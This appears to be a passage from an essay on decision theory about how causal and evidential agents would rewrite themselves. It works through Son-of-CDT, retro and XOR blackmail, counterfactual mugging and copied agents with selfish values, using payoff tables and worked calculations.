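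This difference matters if it restricts which successors are available. Suppose the agent has a single chance to change and must either remain causal or become a timeless agent with no exceptions. Let a be the probability that it will meet a predictor who scans it after 7, with b as before. Becoming timeless gains a × $979,000 from late scans and loses b × $1,000 from early ones. The agent will therefore give up CDT and become a plain timeless agent, as the critic concludes, unless early scans are more than 979 times as likely as late ones. But the critic's own description of the choice also included the version with the exception, which ranks above the plain timeless agent by b × $1,000. The agent can reach this result by comparing whole programs, without dictating any single decision.

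### Would it prefer a full logical decision theorist?

A later objection supports a similar conclusion by comparing results. In its example, a causal agent cares only about how many paperclips exist. It can keep control, hand over to a successor with the 7 a.m. cut-off, or hand over to a full logical decision theorist. The logical decision theorist would make more paperclips because it would gather more resources in problems where the correlation dates from before the handover. According to the objection, the agent will choose this successor because it can get those extra paperclips no other way.

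The objection's weak point is the phrase "bring about". Suppose a predictor scanned the agent at 6 a.m. and will hand over material for a million paperclips if she forecast that its successor would leave a box of a thousand behind. Agents who appoint the logical decision theorist usually get the million. But a causal agent holds the scan and the forecast fixed when it considers the appointment, so it concludes that appointing one would yield a thousand fewer paperclips. When pressed, the proponent of the objection explained that he had been assuming that creating a successor would force the predictor to revise her forecast and put the million in the box. If she does look again, she is in effect making a scan after 7, and a successor with the cut-off would also leave the thousand behind, so the example gives the agent no reason to prefer the full logical decision theorist.

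### How self-modification enters the theory

The 7 a.m. cut-off therefore depends on more than the agent being causal. The agent's list of possible successors must include one that distinguishes early scans from late ones, and the agent must evaluate the rewriting as an event at 7 a.m. that affects only what comes later. If it instead supposed that its algorithm had a different output, and that everything depending on that output changed too, including a forecast made from a 6 a.m. scan, it would install code that takes only B whether the scan was early or late. But an agent that evaluated its options this way would already be following logical decision theory.

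No standard model settles these questions. Yudkowsky observed in 2010 that there was no formal framework in which an agent could compare algorithms, and he conceded that a causal agent might prefer some third algorithm to the ones he was comparing. Demski and colleagues' model of self-modification does not explicitly represent time or causality, so whoever sets up the decision problem decides whether a change affects only the agent's future. In such a model, the cut-off appears only if the set-up makes the 6 a.m. forecast independent of the rewriting, rather than letting it vary with the policy.

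The calculations above also assume that the agent is sure it is the real one and not a simulation, an assumption that came up in counterfactual mugging too. A predictor might make her forecast by simulating the 6 a.m. agent as it rewrites itself at 7. An agent that thought it might be inside this simulation would have an ordinary causal reason to install code that takes only B, because its choice might cause her to fill the box.

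Under these assumptions, a causal agent that can install any policy would turn itself into Son-of-CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same division when they write that, by CDT's standards, an agent should stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem that has already begun.

### Why later descendants keep the same cut-off

Son-of-CDT may rewrite itself again or build other agents. According to Arbital, every later descendant keeps the same cut-off and cares about whether a predictor's knowledge is causally downstream of the moment when the original causal agent first wrote code. A descendant built at noon would therefore use that earlier moment, not noon, as its dividing line.

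Son-of-CDT still ranks its options by their effects as seen from 7 a.m., including the option of building a descendant. Suppose that at noon it considers building one with a noon cut-off. This descendant would take both boxes from a predictor who had scanned Son-of-CDT at 9 a.m. But that predictor could have seen that Son-of-CDT was going to build such a descendant, and would have left box B empty. Seen from 7 a.m., a policy of building this descendant is worth $11,000 with this predictor, while a policy of building one that keeps the 7 a.m. cut-off is worth $990,000.

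It has no reason to move the cut-off back to 5 a.m. either. The descendant would then take only B from a predictor who scanned at 6. Judged from 7 a.m., this gives up $1,000 without changing what is in the box. The original cut-off is better than both alternatives, and the same is true for the descendant's own descendants.

An unmodified causal agent that first gained access to its code at noon would instead install a noon cut-off, and its successor would take both boxes from the predictor who had scanned the original agent at 9. The two agents' successors would go on treating this predictor differently however often they rewrote themselves. Later rewriting would also not change how either agent's successors deal with someone whose knowledge comes from the code as it was before the first change, which leaves them open to blackmail by anyone who kept a copy of that code.

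## Blackmail based on the agent's original code

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows how such blackmail would work by comparing two problems. A causal agent protects itself by rewriting itself in one problem but declines that protection in the other.

### The retro blackmail problem

In the simpler problem, an AI system has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher, known for her honesty, gets hold of its source code, and she can predict perfectly what any system will do once she has its code. She has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. After its release the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the agent will stop it. She is very averse to risk, so she will release it only if she is sure that the agent will pay. (Even a researcher who didn't mind risk would want to be more than 60% sure,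 since she stands to gain $100 million or lose $150 million.)

Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. But if the agent can rewrite itself before she takes the code, it will make itself refuse to pay. She will then read the new code and leave the agent alone.

In the retro blackmail problem, the blackmailer has the agent's original code. The agent knows about the virus and the demand. After she has taken the code, but before she decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay. She knows this and uses the original code to predict whether it will do so.

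The researcher never sees the agent's new code. If the agent could show it to her, changing the code would causally affect her decision, and a causal agent would make the change. A researcher who wants the money therefore has good reason not to look at the new code.

### Why the causal agent declines

The causal agent thinks of the researcher as reasoning about another instance of itself, which starts from the original code and faces the same choice. Nothing the agent does now affects that instance. So it takes each thing the instance might do and works out what it would lose itself:

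| | Instance accepts the change, so no virus | Instance declines, so she releases the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts the change | $0 | $150 million |
| Agent declines the change | $0 | $100 million |

If the instance accepts, the agent is safe whatever it does. If the instance declines, the researcher will blackmail the agent, which will lose $50 million more if it has bound itself to refuse than if it is free to pay. Declining is never worse and may be better, so the agent declines. The instance runs the same code, so it declines too, and the researcher collects $100 million.

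The agent would even pay to stay unprotected. Let s be the probability it gives to the instance declining the protection. It expects to lose s × $150 million if it accepts the protection and s × $100 million if it declines, a difference of s × $50 million. If its programmers offered to cancel the protection for a fee, it would pay any amount below that difference. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* points out that s can consistently be 1. An agent that expects to decline has reason to expect that an instance running its code will decline too, and that belief makes declining look best. At s = 1 the agent would pay $49 million to avoid the change, because $49 million plus the $100 million ransom is less than $150 million. If the researcher foresees all this, the agent ends up $149 million poorer, when it could have accepted the change and lost nothing.

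The opposite belief is also consistent. An agent certain that the instance will accept expects no blackmail either way, and might accept because it has nothing to lose. But even the slightest doubt would make it decline.

It makes no difference whether the theft comes before or after the agent's chance to rewrite itself, as long as the researcher gets the original code. A co-author of the paper makes this point in an online discussion, *Why isn’t the following decision theory optimal?*. An agent that foresees the theft will still decline to rewrite itself, since no change it makes now can alter the original code that the researcher will steal.

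### The reasoning that accepts the change

Another agent could start from the same facts and accept. The instance that the researcher reasons about has this agent's code and faces the same choice, so it will reason the same way and reach the same conclusion. The researcher will foresee that conclusion. If it is to accept, she will never release the virus, and if it is to decline, the agent will lose $100 million. The agent therefore accepts.

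This agent compares only two cells of the table, the top left and the bottom right. In the other two cells, the agent and the instance act differently, which cannot happen if the researcher's predictions are perfect. The causal agent can agree with this and would bet that the instance will make the same choice it does, but it doesn't use that belief when it compares its options.

### Choosing a policy and choosing for every instance

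In the simpler blackmail problem, the causal agent goes wrong by updating, and an updateless agent would be safe. But *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* notes that an updateless version of causal decision theory still pays in the retro blackmail problem.

The division into branches explains why. In the simpler problem, judged from before the theft, a policy of refusing lowers the probability of blackmail from one to zero, so updating falls short of the best policy. In the retro problem, a causal agent judging from any time after its code was written gives blackmail the same probability s under both policies, so refusing is worth −s × $150 million and paying −s × $100 million. By the agent's own calculation, the problem is like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and the best policy is to do what looks best once the threat arrives.

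The agent needs a different account of what its choice controls. It has to choose as logical decision theorists do, as if its choice also determined what the instance of its algorithm in the researcher's reasoning does. The probability of blackmail is then one if the algorithm pays and zero if it refuses.

This idea doesn't make an agent updateless, either. In counterfactual mugging, an agent might accept that its algorithm also determines what the predictor would have done on tails, but if it has updated on seeing heads, it gives tails a probability of zero and still keeps its $10. The person who opened the online discussion cites this as a case that timeless decision theory gets wrong. Updateless decision theory combines the two ideas. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has access to its own source code and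 to a string that records all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output.

One might hope to get the same result from causal reasoning by moving the point of view further back. The person who opened the discussion proposed that an agent should always do what a causal agent would have wished to precommit to, at the earliest possible time. Judged from before the code was written, a policy of refusing does affect what the researcher will find in it, so an agent following this rule would refuse. But a self-modifying causal agent can't get there by itself, because it judges every change from a time when its code already exists. (Whether anyone should honour commitments they never made is a separate question.)

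The paper's co-author added that committing earlier helps only when the correlation has an earlier cause. In his example, which resembles the one about strangers who write an identical program, two alien species build AIs soon after the universe begins, too far apart to have exchanged any signal, and the AIs later play a Prisoner's Dilemma. However early one AI had committed, that could not have affected the other. His questioner agreed that the AIs should cooperate if they discovered they had identical code, but doubted that the reasoning of any two living humans is linked closely enough to matter. He also asked how to weigh such links between algorithms that are merely similar, and the co-author replied that nobody knew.

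*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes one exact procedure that refuses in the retro problem. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst: losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. Starting with the best, it searches for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that one of its policies leads to that outcome. It finds no proof that paying leads to losing nothing, since an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It finds such a proof for refusing, because the researcher's instance would refuse too and she would never release the virus. So the agent refuses, without needing to rewrite itself.

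The procedure needs a computer that can always tell whether a proof exists, which is impossible to build, and it is little use where outcomes are uncertain. It can also go wrong when applied to other programs. If a program provably never takes some option, the statement "if it took this option, it would get the best outcome" counts as true in logic, however bad the option is.

The procedure also doesn't protect an agent from everyone who knows how it works. Suppose the agent and a human each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each gets the number of dollars they wrote if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. The human knows the agent is good enough at predicting to foresee their choice, so they write 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, so the human gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

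### Stable, updateless and still exploitable

Son-of-CDT is updateless and does not want to move its cut-off, yet it will pay $100 million to anyone who can use the original code to threaten it in this way. If ten people have copies of the code and each prepares a virus, it will pay each of them.

A blackmailer may not need the code. If they knew only that the system started as a causal agent able to rewrite itself, they could work through the table above and conclude that the system had left itself free to pay.

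### Are such cases too rare to matter?

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that anyone with the original source code can create a new problem that began before the agent rewrote itself. This is its response to the objection that an agent does well enough if it does well in every problem that begins after its rewriting. The number of these earlier problems therefore depends on how many people have the code and what they stand to gain by using it, and they have a reason to try if the agent is known to pay.

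The people most likely to have the code are the agent's own programmers. The paper describes a case in which they play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their system and predict its move with 90% accuracy. Suppose they cooperate whenever they expect it to, and the payoffs are the same as in the game with the clone. The system would then average 1.8 by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting. A causal agent that they examined before it could rewrite itself would defect. Yudkowsky and Soares add that programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. Arbital mentions agents that run on Ethereum, a public blockchain, as an example of machines whose code others might know.

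Refusing can also be the better policy when the blackmailer predicts imperfectly. Suppose she always blackmails agents that would pay, and with probability e mistakenly blackmails those that would refuse. Refusing then loses e × $150 million on average, which is less than the $100 million lost by paying as long as e is below two thirds. The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a blackmailer demands $1,000 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage, so an agent choosing for every instance of its algorithm should refuse only if she wrongly targets refusers less than 0.1% of the time.

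The statistician Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that Newcomb's problem isn't pure science fiction, because moderately accurate predictors are feasible today. His predictor sorts people into categories and predicts each person's choice from how others in the same category have chosen. He thinks a person facing such a predictor should take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends. But he argues that predicting a person near-perfectly would require simulating her thoughts. She then couldn't tell whether she was the simulation, so she would have a causal reason to take one box.

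The same thought might rescue the causal agent from retro blackmail. Suppose it gives probability c to being a simulation the researcher is running, cares about the real agent's money, and expects its counterpart to decline. If it is the simulation, accepting the change stops her from releasing the virus and saves the real agent $100 million. If it is real, accepting costs $50 million. It should therefore accept if c is above one third, and at c = ½ accepting gains it $25 million in expectation. Cooper and colleagues explain how this differs from the logical theories. An agent that might be a simulation thinks its choice affects either the prediction or its real behaviour, depending on whether it is simulated or real, whereas a logical decision theorist thinks its choice settles both.

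But a researcher who has the source code can often predict what the agent will do without simulating it. If she sees that the code compares options by their causal effects, she can deduce that the agent will decline, much as a reader of the table can. An agent that knows she works this way has little reason to think it is in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with an accurate prediction of itself even when the prediction isn't a simulation, but this is much more controversial than assuming that an agent can be unsure whether it is in a simulation that someone is actually running.

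### Are they unfair?

Defenders of causal decision theory have long complained that problems like Newcomb's punish rational agents. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on behaviour, a condition much like premise 4 of the argument from self-modification. A researcher who released her virus on every agent that had started out causal would be unfair by this standard. The researcher in the retro problem would spare such an agent if she foresaw that it would protect itself. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no exact definition of fairness. If someone punishes whoever acts the same way as a copy of one particular agent, that agent always loses and others can escape, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour.

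Arbital observes that supporters of each theory have their own view of which problems are fair. Causal decision theorists consider a problem fair only if its results depend on the physical act and not on anyone's prediction of it, which rules out retro blackmail. Schwarz raises a similar objection to the advice to refuse a blackmailer, arguing that someone already being blackmailed can't choose not to be. His objection is weaker in the retro problem, where the agent chooses whether to protect itself before any threat arrives. A causal decision theorist can still answer that the researcher already has the old code when the agent makes this choice, and that nothing the agent does will change what she concludes from it.

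## What evidential agents become, and what was learned before the change

An evidential agent can also want to rewrite itself. It compares possible successors by what it would expect to happen if it learned that it had installed each one. A forecast based on an old scan can therefore give the agent a reason to install a successor, provided that installing that successor would be evidence about the forecast. So the date of the scan may not matter to an evidential agent, though it matters a great deal to a causal one. But what an agent already knows when it rewrites itself matters for both kinds.

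### The mugging at noon

Suppose an agent can rewrite itself at noon and will face counterfactual mugging with the same stakes as before ($10 to pay on heads, $100 to gain on tails). It may learn the result of the coin flip before or after noon. The predictor may also scan the agent before or after noon. If she scans it before noon, she can work out what it will install, as in the 7 a.m. example.

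| | Scan after noon | Scan before noon |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has not seen the coin by noon | Both kinds of agent install a successor that pays | The evidential agent installs one that pays, the causal agent one that refuses |
| Agent has seen heads by noon | Both install one that refuses | Both install one that refuses |

Let p be the probability the agent gives to tails at noon. Let d be how much more probable a forecast of payment is if the agent installs a successor that pays than if it installs one that refuses. Installing the one that pays then gains

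p × d × $100 − (1 − p) × $10

For a causal agent, d measures only how much the rewriting affects the forecast, while for an evidential agent it measures how strongly the rewriting is evidence about the forecast. If a perfect predictor scans after noon, d is 1 for both, and an agent that hasn't seen the coin gains $45 on average by installing a successor that pays. If the predictor scanned before noon, d is 0 for the causal agent, which would lose $5 on average by installing that successor. But d is still 1 for an evidential agent that takes its choice at noon as a sure sign of what the scan revealed, so it again gains $45. Once either agent has seen heads, p is 0 and paying loses $10, whatever d is.

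The evidence about the scan can be weak. With p at one half, the evidential agent installs a successor that pays whenever d is above 0.1, so a predictor that is right just over 55% of the time is enough. Even without seeing the coin, the agent can learn enough that it would no longer install a successor that pays. If d is 1 and a rumour raises the probability of heads to 90%, paying still gains $1 on average, but at 95% it loses $4.50.

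In an interview published as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano also treats updatelessness as separate from the choice between causal and evidential reasoning. The formula has a similar division, since causal and evidential agents can disagree about d but not about p.

### Why an evidential agent would want to change

An evidential agent already takes only box B in Newcomb's problem. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) uses two variants of the problem to test whether such an agent still has reason to change. In these variants, the agent makes an extra choice before it faces the boxes, and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

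In one variant, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. In the other, it can look into the opaque box before choosing.

| | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Contract offered before the forecast | Signs, takes only B, expects $700,000 | Declines, takes only B, expects $990,000 |
| Chance to look into B | Doesn't care whether it looks, takes both, expects $501,000 | Doesn't look, takes only B, expects $990,000 |

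The contract works for the causal agent because the fine is larger than the $1,000 in box A and the predictor knows about the signature. If the offer came after the forecast, the agent would decline. The $501,000 in the bottom row is based on the assumption that box B is equally likely to be full or empty. A causal agent that foresaw the predictor's forecast would expect only $11,000 without the contract, so it would pay up to $989,000 for it.

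As with the transparent boxes, the evidential agent would take both boxes once it had seen what was in B, so it prefers not to look. How much it would pay to avoid looking depends on what it counts as evidence. Everitt and colleagues distinguish an action-evidential agent, which treats only its next act as evidence, from a policy-evidential agent, which treats its whole plan as evidence. The action-evidential agent values the plan "look, then take both" at $501,000, so it would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking. The policy-evidential agent values the same plan at $11,000, so it would pay up to $979,000.

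The philosopher David Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with him, but they think the ordinary Newcomb's problem doesn't prove his point, since other decision theories give the same advice there. The variant where the agent can look fits his complaint better, because the agent would pay to stay ignorant of something it could see for free.

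A policy-evidential agent values "look, but take only B whatever you see" at $990,000, the same as not looking. But it can't rely on itself to follow this plan, because it would change its mind once it saw inside the box. If it knew someone was about to open the box in front of it, it would gain $979,000 by rewriting itself first. EDT is therefore not reflectively stable either.

This assumes that the agent compares its options in the right way when it decides whether to bind itself. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers an evidential agent that can put $1,001 in escrow before it sees two transparent boxes, and gets the deposit back only if it leaves box A behind. With the deposit in place, taking both boxes would leave it a dollar worse off than taking only B. The predictor is perfect, so any plan that ends with taking only B yields a million dollars, with or without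 the deposit. If the agent compares all its plans as though it could carry out any of them, it sees no benefit in the deposit and would not pay even a small fee to make it. If it considers only plans it would carry out, it expects a million dollars with the deposit and $1,000 without, so it makes the deposit. The post leaves open whether the second method still counts as ordinary EDT. Similarly, an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself has a reason to change only if it admits that it would otherwise take both boxes.

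### What the agent learned too early

In some problems only the evidential agent needs to rewrite itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes one, which other writers call XOR blackmail. Rumours suggest a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost a wealthy agent $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts perfectly whether the agent would pay her. She sends the agent a message asking for $100 million in only two cases: there is no scandal and it would pay, or there is a scandal and it would refuse. The message explains all this but doesn't say which case holds.

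After reading the message, an evidential agent pays, because it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. A causal agent refuses, since paying can't prevent a scandal.

Before any message arrives, the evidential agent sees the matter differently. The figures are expected losses in millions of dollars:

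- A policy of paying loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2.
- A policy of refusing loses 0.004 × 150 = 0.6.

The chance of a scandal is the same under both policies, and the agent controls only when it receives the message. An evidential agent that can rewrite itself before the message arrives will therefore install a policy of refusing to pay, which saves it $99.6 million on average. If it can rewrite itself only after reading the message, it will leave itself willing to pay. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* counts this among the problems that an updateless version of EDT solves.

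Learning too much can also spoil a bargain. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power. Both might benefit from an arrangement in which, if only one gains power, that one helps the other. But if Alice learns before committing that she is the one with power, she may no longer have a reason to take part.

An agent that might be inside the predictor's simulation could choose differently, as in the retro blackmail problem. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers a predictor who simulates the agent once with box B full and once with it empty, before the real choice. The agent should then assign a probability of two thirds to being in a simulation. In the mugging, even a causal agent that sees heads will pay if it assigns a probability above 1/11 to being in a simulation run after the coin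 really landed tails, because the possible $100 for the real agent then outweighs the $10. The bottom row of the noon table assumes the agent is certain it is not in such a simulation.

Changing as early as possible may not be a good choice by everyone's standards. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* predicts that an evidential agent's successor will succeed in Newcomb-like problems that the agent anticipated. But the post warns that an agent free to rewrite itself might do so at the moment of its creation, when it knows almost nothing. The agent would expect to lose nothing by changing then, but the beliefs it holds at that point may be poor ones to keep.

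### When the agent knows itself too well

The evidential agent pays after an early scan only if its choice at noon is evidence about that scan. An agent that already knows what it will choose can't learn anything from choosing it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* points out that if an agent is certain it won't do something, that act has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Everitt and colleagues avoid this technical problem by requiring that the agent's model always give every act a nonzero probability.

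Leaving only a tiny chance of taking an action can also cause trouble. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* also describes an agent that is almost certain to take a poor option and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck it. Conditional on taking the best option, the agent has a damaged circuit and should pay a significant sum to be reset, so the best option looks worse than it is.

Self-knowledge can weaken the evidence an agent gets from its own choice, even if the agent isn't certain what it will do. Suppose the scan before noon measures how inclined the agent is to keep commitments, and the predictor relies on this alone. If the agent doesn't know how inclined it is, it can learn something about that from what it installs. If it already knows, it learns nothing more about the scan from its choice, so d is zero and it installs a successor that refuses, as a causal agent would.

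Philosophers call this reasoning the tickle defence and usually offer it in support of EDT. Someone who has already noticed the urge (the "tickle") behind an act learns nothing more from the act itself. Everitt and colleagues prove a related result, that action-evidential and causal agents make the same choices if only one hidden state is possible, meaning that no hidden facts about the agent remain uncertain.

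Their example of a parasite shows why a defender of EDT would want the agent to know itself. The parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and half of all agents have it. An agent can have a doctor remove it, which loses the agent 4 units of utility, or risk an illness that would lose it 10. It may also meet a kitten, which infected agents are more likely to pet. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet the kitten and takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy. It therefore values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and stays at home. The action-evidential agent, which doesn't count the plan as evidence in advance, values skipping the doctor at about −4.3 and goes. An agent that already knew how fond it was of cats would have no reason to treat its plan as evidence about its health. But the same kind of self-knowledge would lose it the $45 it expects from a predictor who measured its inclinations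 before noon.

How much self-knowledge matters depends on how the predictor works. If she traces the agent's whole computation to its end, the agent won't learn everything she found out just by knowing its own inclinations. It would have to know its decision before making it. An agent that knew every hidden fact about itself would, in effect, turn itself into Son-of-CDT.

Some agents can't get the self-knowledge they need, and choosing a policy early doesn't help them. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes equal numbers of robots that enjoy smoking and robots that don't. A hunter destroys every robot that enjoys smoking, whether or not it smokes. The robots use their tastes to decide what to do, but they can learn what those tastes are only from their own acts. An evidential robot that enjoys smoking nearly always abstains, because smoking would be evidence that the hunter will destroy it.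 In equilibrium, it smokes only one and a half times as often as a robot that smokes only by random error. A causal robot with the same tastes would smoke, since abstaining wouldn't save it. The evidential robot's successor would abstain too, because the robot has made no observation that it could undo by returning to its earlier beliefs.

### Whose correlations the successor uses

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* describes the evidential agent's successor, "Son of EDT", as roughly a policy-evidential agent. Finnveden argues that this successor differs from the most natural version of updateless EDT. To separate the issue from prediction, he assumes that nobody observes or predicts anyone else's choice, and that choices are correlated only because agents may run similar algorithms.

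In his example, Alice and Bob each deploy a program, and each program can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy either a program that never pays or an updateless evidential program that uses her prior beliefs. She thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either kind, and that two updateless programs would almost certainly act alike. But she doesn't think her choice is evidence about Bob's choice, or about what his program will do.

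The updateless program would pay, because it takes paying as evidence that a similar program on Bob's side will pay too, which makes paying worth about ½ × $10 − $1 = $4. But Alice expects the same amount from Bob whichever program she deploys. The updateless one would cost her a dollar and gain her nothing, so she deploys the one that never pays. Finnveden concludes that an evidential agent wants its successor to help those the agent was correlated with when it made the change, even if the successor is correlated with different people. Similarly, son-of-CDT doesn't cooperate with strangers who happen to write an identical program after it exists.

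The disagreement would disappear if installing a policy were evidence about exactly the same things as later acting on it. Participants in a discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* said this assumption would rule out examples like Alice's. One of them defended it as part of the fairness assumption that payoffs depend only on behaviour. Another doubted that a human who programs an AI to take some action would be correlated with the same agents as a superintelligence that decides 1,000 years later whether to take it. The human's choice would probably correlate mostly with the choices of other humans and other evolved species, and the superintelligence's with those of other superintelligences. If so, the human has no evidential reason to want the machine to cooperate because of the machine's own correlations.

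The successor can still use what it learns later, though perhaps in an unexpected way. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol in a circle, where each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's. In each case, choosing to help raises the probability of the corresponding choice by 0.5. Alice does best to help Carol, the person whose choice is evidence about her own. Bob's corresponding choice is to help Alice, so by helping Carol, Alice expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

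Now suppose that each of these links is equally likely to be perfect or absent, and that checking whether one exists costs $0.10. If Alice checks whether her choice is linked to Bob's and helps only if it is, her expected gain falls to $0.15, because Bob will make his help depend on the separate link between himself and Carol. If she instead checks whether Carol's choice is linked to hers, her expected gain rises to $0.90. Bob's corresponding policy is then to help Alice whenever her choice is linked to his, and those are the only cases in which her choice is evidence about him. So an evidential agent would want its successor to investigate who could have influenced the agent's own choice in this way.

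The successor must leave one fact out of that investigation, namely what its parent chose. Once Carol takes Alice's choice as given, nothing Carol does can change its probability, so she appears to have no influence. If all three reasoned like this, none would have a reason to send money.

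## Agents that are copied, and self-interest

An updateless agent that pays the mugger after seeing heads knows that the coin landed heads. It differs from other agents in still giving weight to what would have happened on tails. One can interpret this as a refusal to use evidence or as a refusal to let its values change. On the second interpretation, an ordinary agent cares about both outcomes before the toss and stops caring about one of them when it sees the result, so an agent that makes itself updateless is protecting its current values.

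Both readings fit the formula for expected utility, because it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability. After heads, the tails term vanishes if the probability of tails falls to zero, or if the agent keeps the old probability but becomes indifferent to what happens on tails. The agent refuses to pay in either case.

The second reading allows for agents that are only partly updateless. Suppose that after seeing heads, an agent cares w times as much about the tails side as about the heads side. It pays the mugger if w × $100 is more than $10, so w only has to be above 0.1. If the mugger asked for $100 and the gain on the tails side were $101, a fully updateless agent would still pay, but this one would pay only if w were above about 0.99.

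### Learning which copy one is

Suppose a person thinks at 7 a.m. that a bell has a 50% chance of ringing at 8. Either his future self who hears the bell or the one who hears silence must stub a toe, and at 7 he doesn't mind which. Just after the bell rings, he strongly prefers that it be the one who hears silence. Only his beliefs seem to have changed, since he always cared about what would happen to him and now knows that he is the one who hears the bell.

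This is harder to say if someone duplicates him at 7 and takes the two copies to different cities, only one of which has a bell that will ring. Until 8, neither copy cares which of them stubs a toe. The copy who then hears the bell starts to care far more about himself, although the other copy is as real as before. The person waiting for the duplication knows that there will be two of him and cares about both, so his concern narrows somewhere between the duplication and the bell, even if each copy cared about himself all along and didn't know which one he was. Someone could insist that he was only unsure which copy he would become, but that dispute is probably verbal, because either his preferences change or they stay fixed on "the real me" and that phrase comes to refer to someone else.

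An altruist needn't change in this way. If he would give the money to a good cause, he will still pay $1 so that the other copy receives $2, because the other copy can do as much good with it. With a single city and no duplicate, it is less clear what an altruist wants, because some people still care about those who would have lived in the world where the bell stayed silent, and others don't.

A defender of this reading compares the ordinary agent to a creature whose goals change every midnight. On Monday it wants to create art, and on Tuesday, joy. On Monday it would stop the change if it could, but on Tuesday it isn't irrational for pursuing joy and has no special reason to go back to Monday's projects. If seeing into the boxes in Newcomb's problem changes an agent's values in the same way, its earlier wish to bind itself gives it little reason to leave the $1,000 behind now. The defender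 accepts this conclusion but still finds updateless decision theory more appealing than its rivals.

### Giving up one unit so that the other copy gets two

The discussion of Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* contains an example of a selfish agent with a reason to change itself. Someone is about to copy the agent, and afterwards one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, the agent cares equally about both future copies, but each copy will care only about itself once it knows which one it is.

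Suppose the copies wake with their eyes shut in two rooms, Left and Right, and both will face this choice. Before the copying, the agent can see that the copies will have 2 units between them if both keep the unit, and 4 if both give. It therefore rewrites itself so that both will give.

If the same agent gets access to its code only after the copying, the Left copy cares only about itself. As in the copied Prisoner's Dilemma, a causal agent then doesn't modify itself, and neither does its twin. An evidential agent gives without needing to rewrite itself, as long as its giving raises the other copy's probability of giving by more than one half.

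Suppose that only the Left copy will have a choice. Before the copying, giving is worth 2 units in total and keeping is worth 1, so the agent again rewrites itself to give. After the copying, but before the copies open their eyes, each has an even chance of being Left. An evidential agent that is certain the other copy will adopt the same policy expects ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 from giving and ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ from keeping. A causal agent expects to lose half a unit by committing to give. Once the Left copy opens its eyes, it gets nothing by giving and 1 unit by keeping, and the other copy has no choice that could be linked to its own.

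| When the agent can first rewrite itself | Both copies choose | Only the Left copy chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the copying | Both kinds of agent install giving | Both kinds install giving |
| After the copying, eyes shut | The evidential agent gives, the causal agent keeps | The evidential agent gives, the causal agent keeps |
| Eyes open, as the Left copy | The evidential agent gives, the causal agent keeps | Both keep |

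The right-hand column works like the mugging, with the Right copy in place of the tails outcome. An agent in the mugging can defend refusing to pay by pointing out that tails didn't happen, but the Left copy has no similar defense, because the Right copy exists and is in the next room.

Nothing in the left-hand column requires concern for the other copy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, describes a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. It and a perfect copy, given exactly the same inputs, must each either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand. Since the two can't choose differently, he thinks each should send the million, and he thinks the argument works equally well before and after the copying. Critics of the change-of-values reading have similarly argued that a decision theory doesn't itself contain any values and that a completely selfish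 agent can cooperate with its twin. The reading is therefore more convincing when one version of an agent makes itself worse off for the sake of another.

In a comment on Carlsmith's post, Vladimir Nesov nonetheless extends it to causal agents. He suggests thinking of a causal agent as caring only about the future it can affect. On this view, the agent's drift is a gradual loss of values that ends when it becomes Son-of-CDT.

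### Freezing or rewinding selfish values

Dai asks how selfishness could work in an agent at all, and finds three possible designs:

1. The agent values only what it perceives, as does AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent.
2. The agent has fixed preferences about the world, and these contain a detailed description of one individual whose welfare counts for more.
3. The agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

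Agents with the first or third design refuse to pay the mugger, and they would want to change themselves. The second design is stable, but humans can't start out with it, because nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain.

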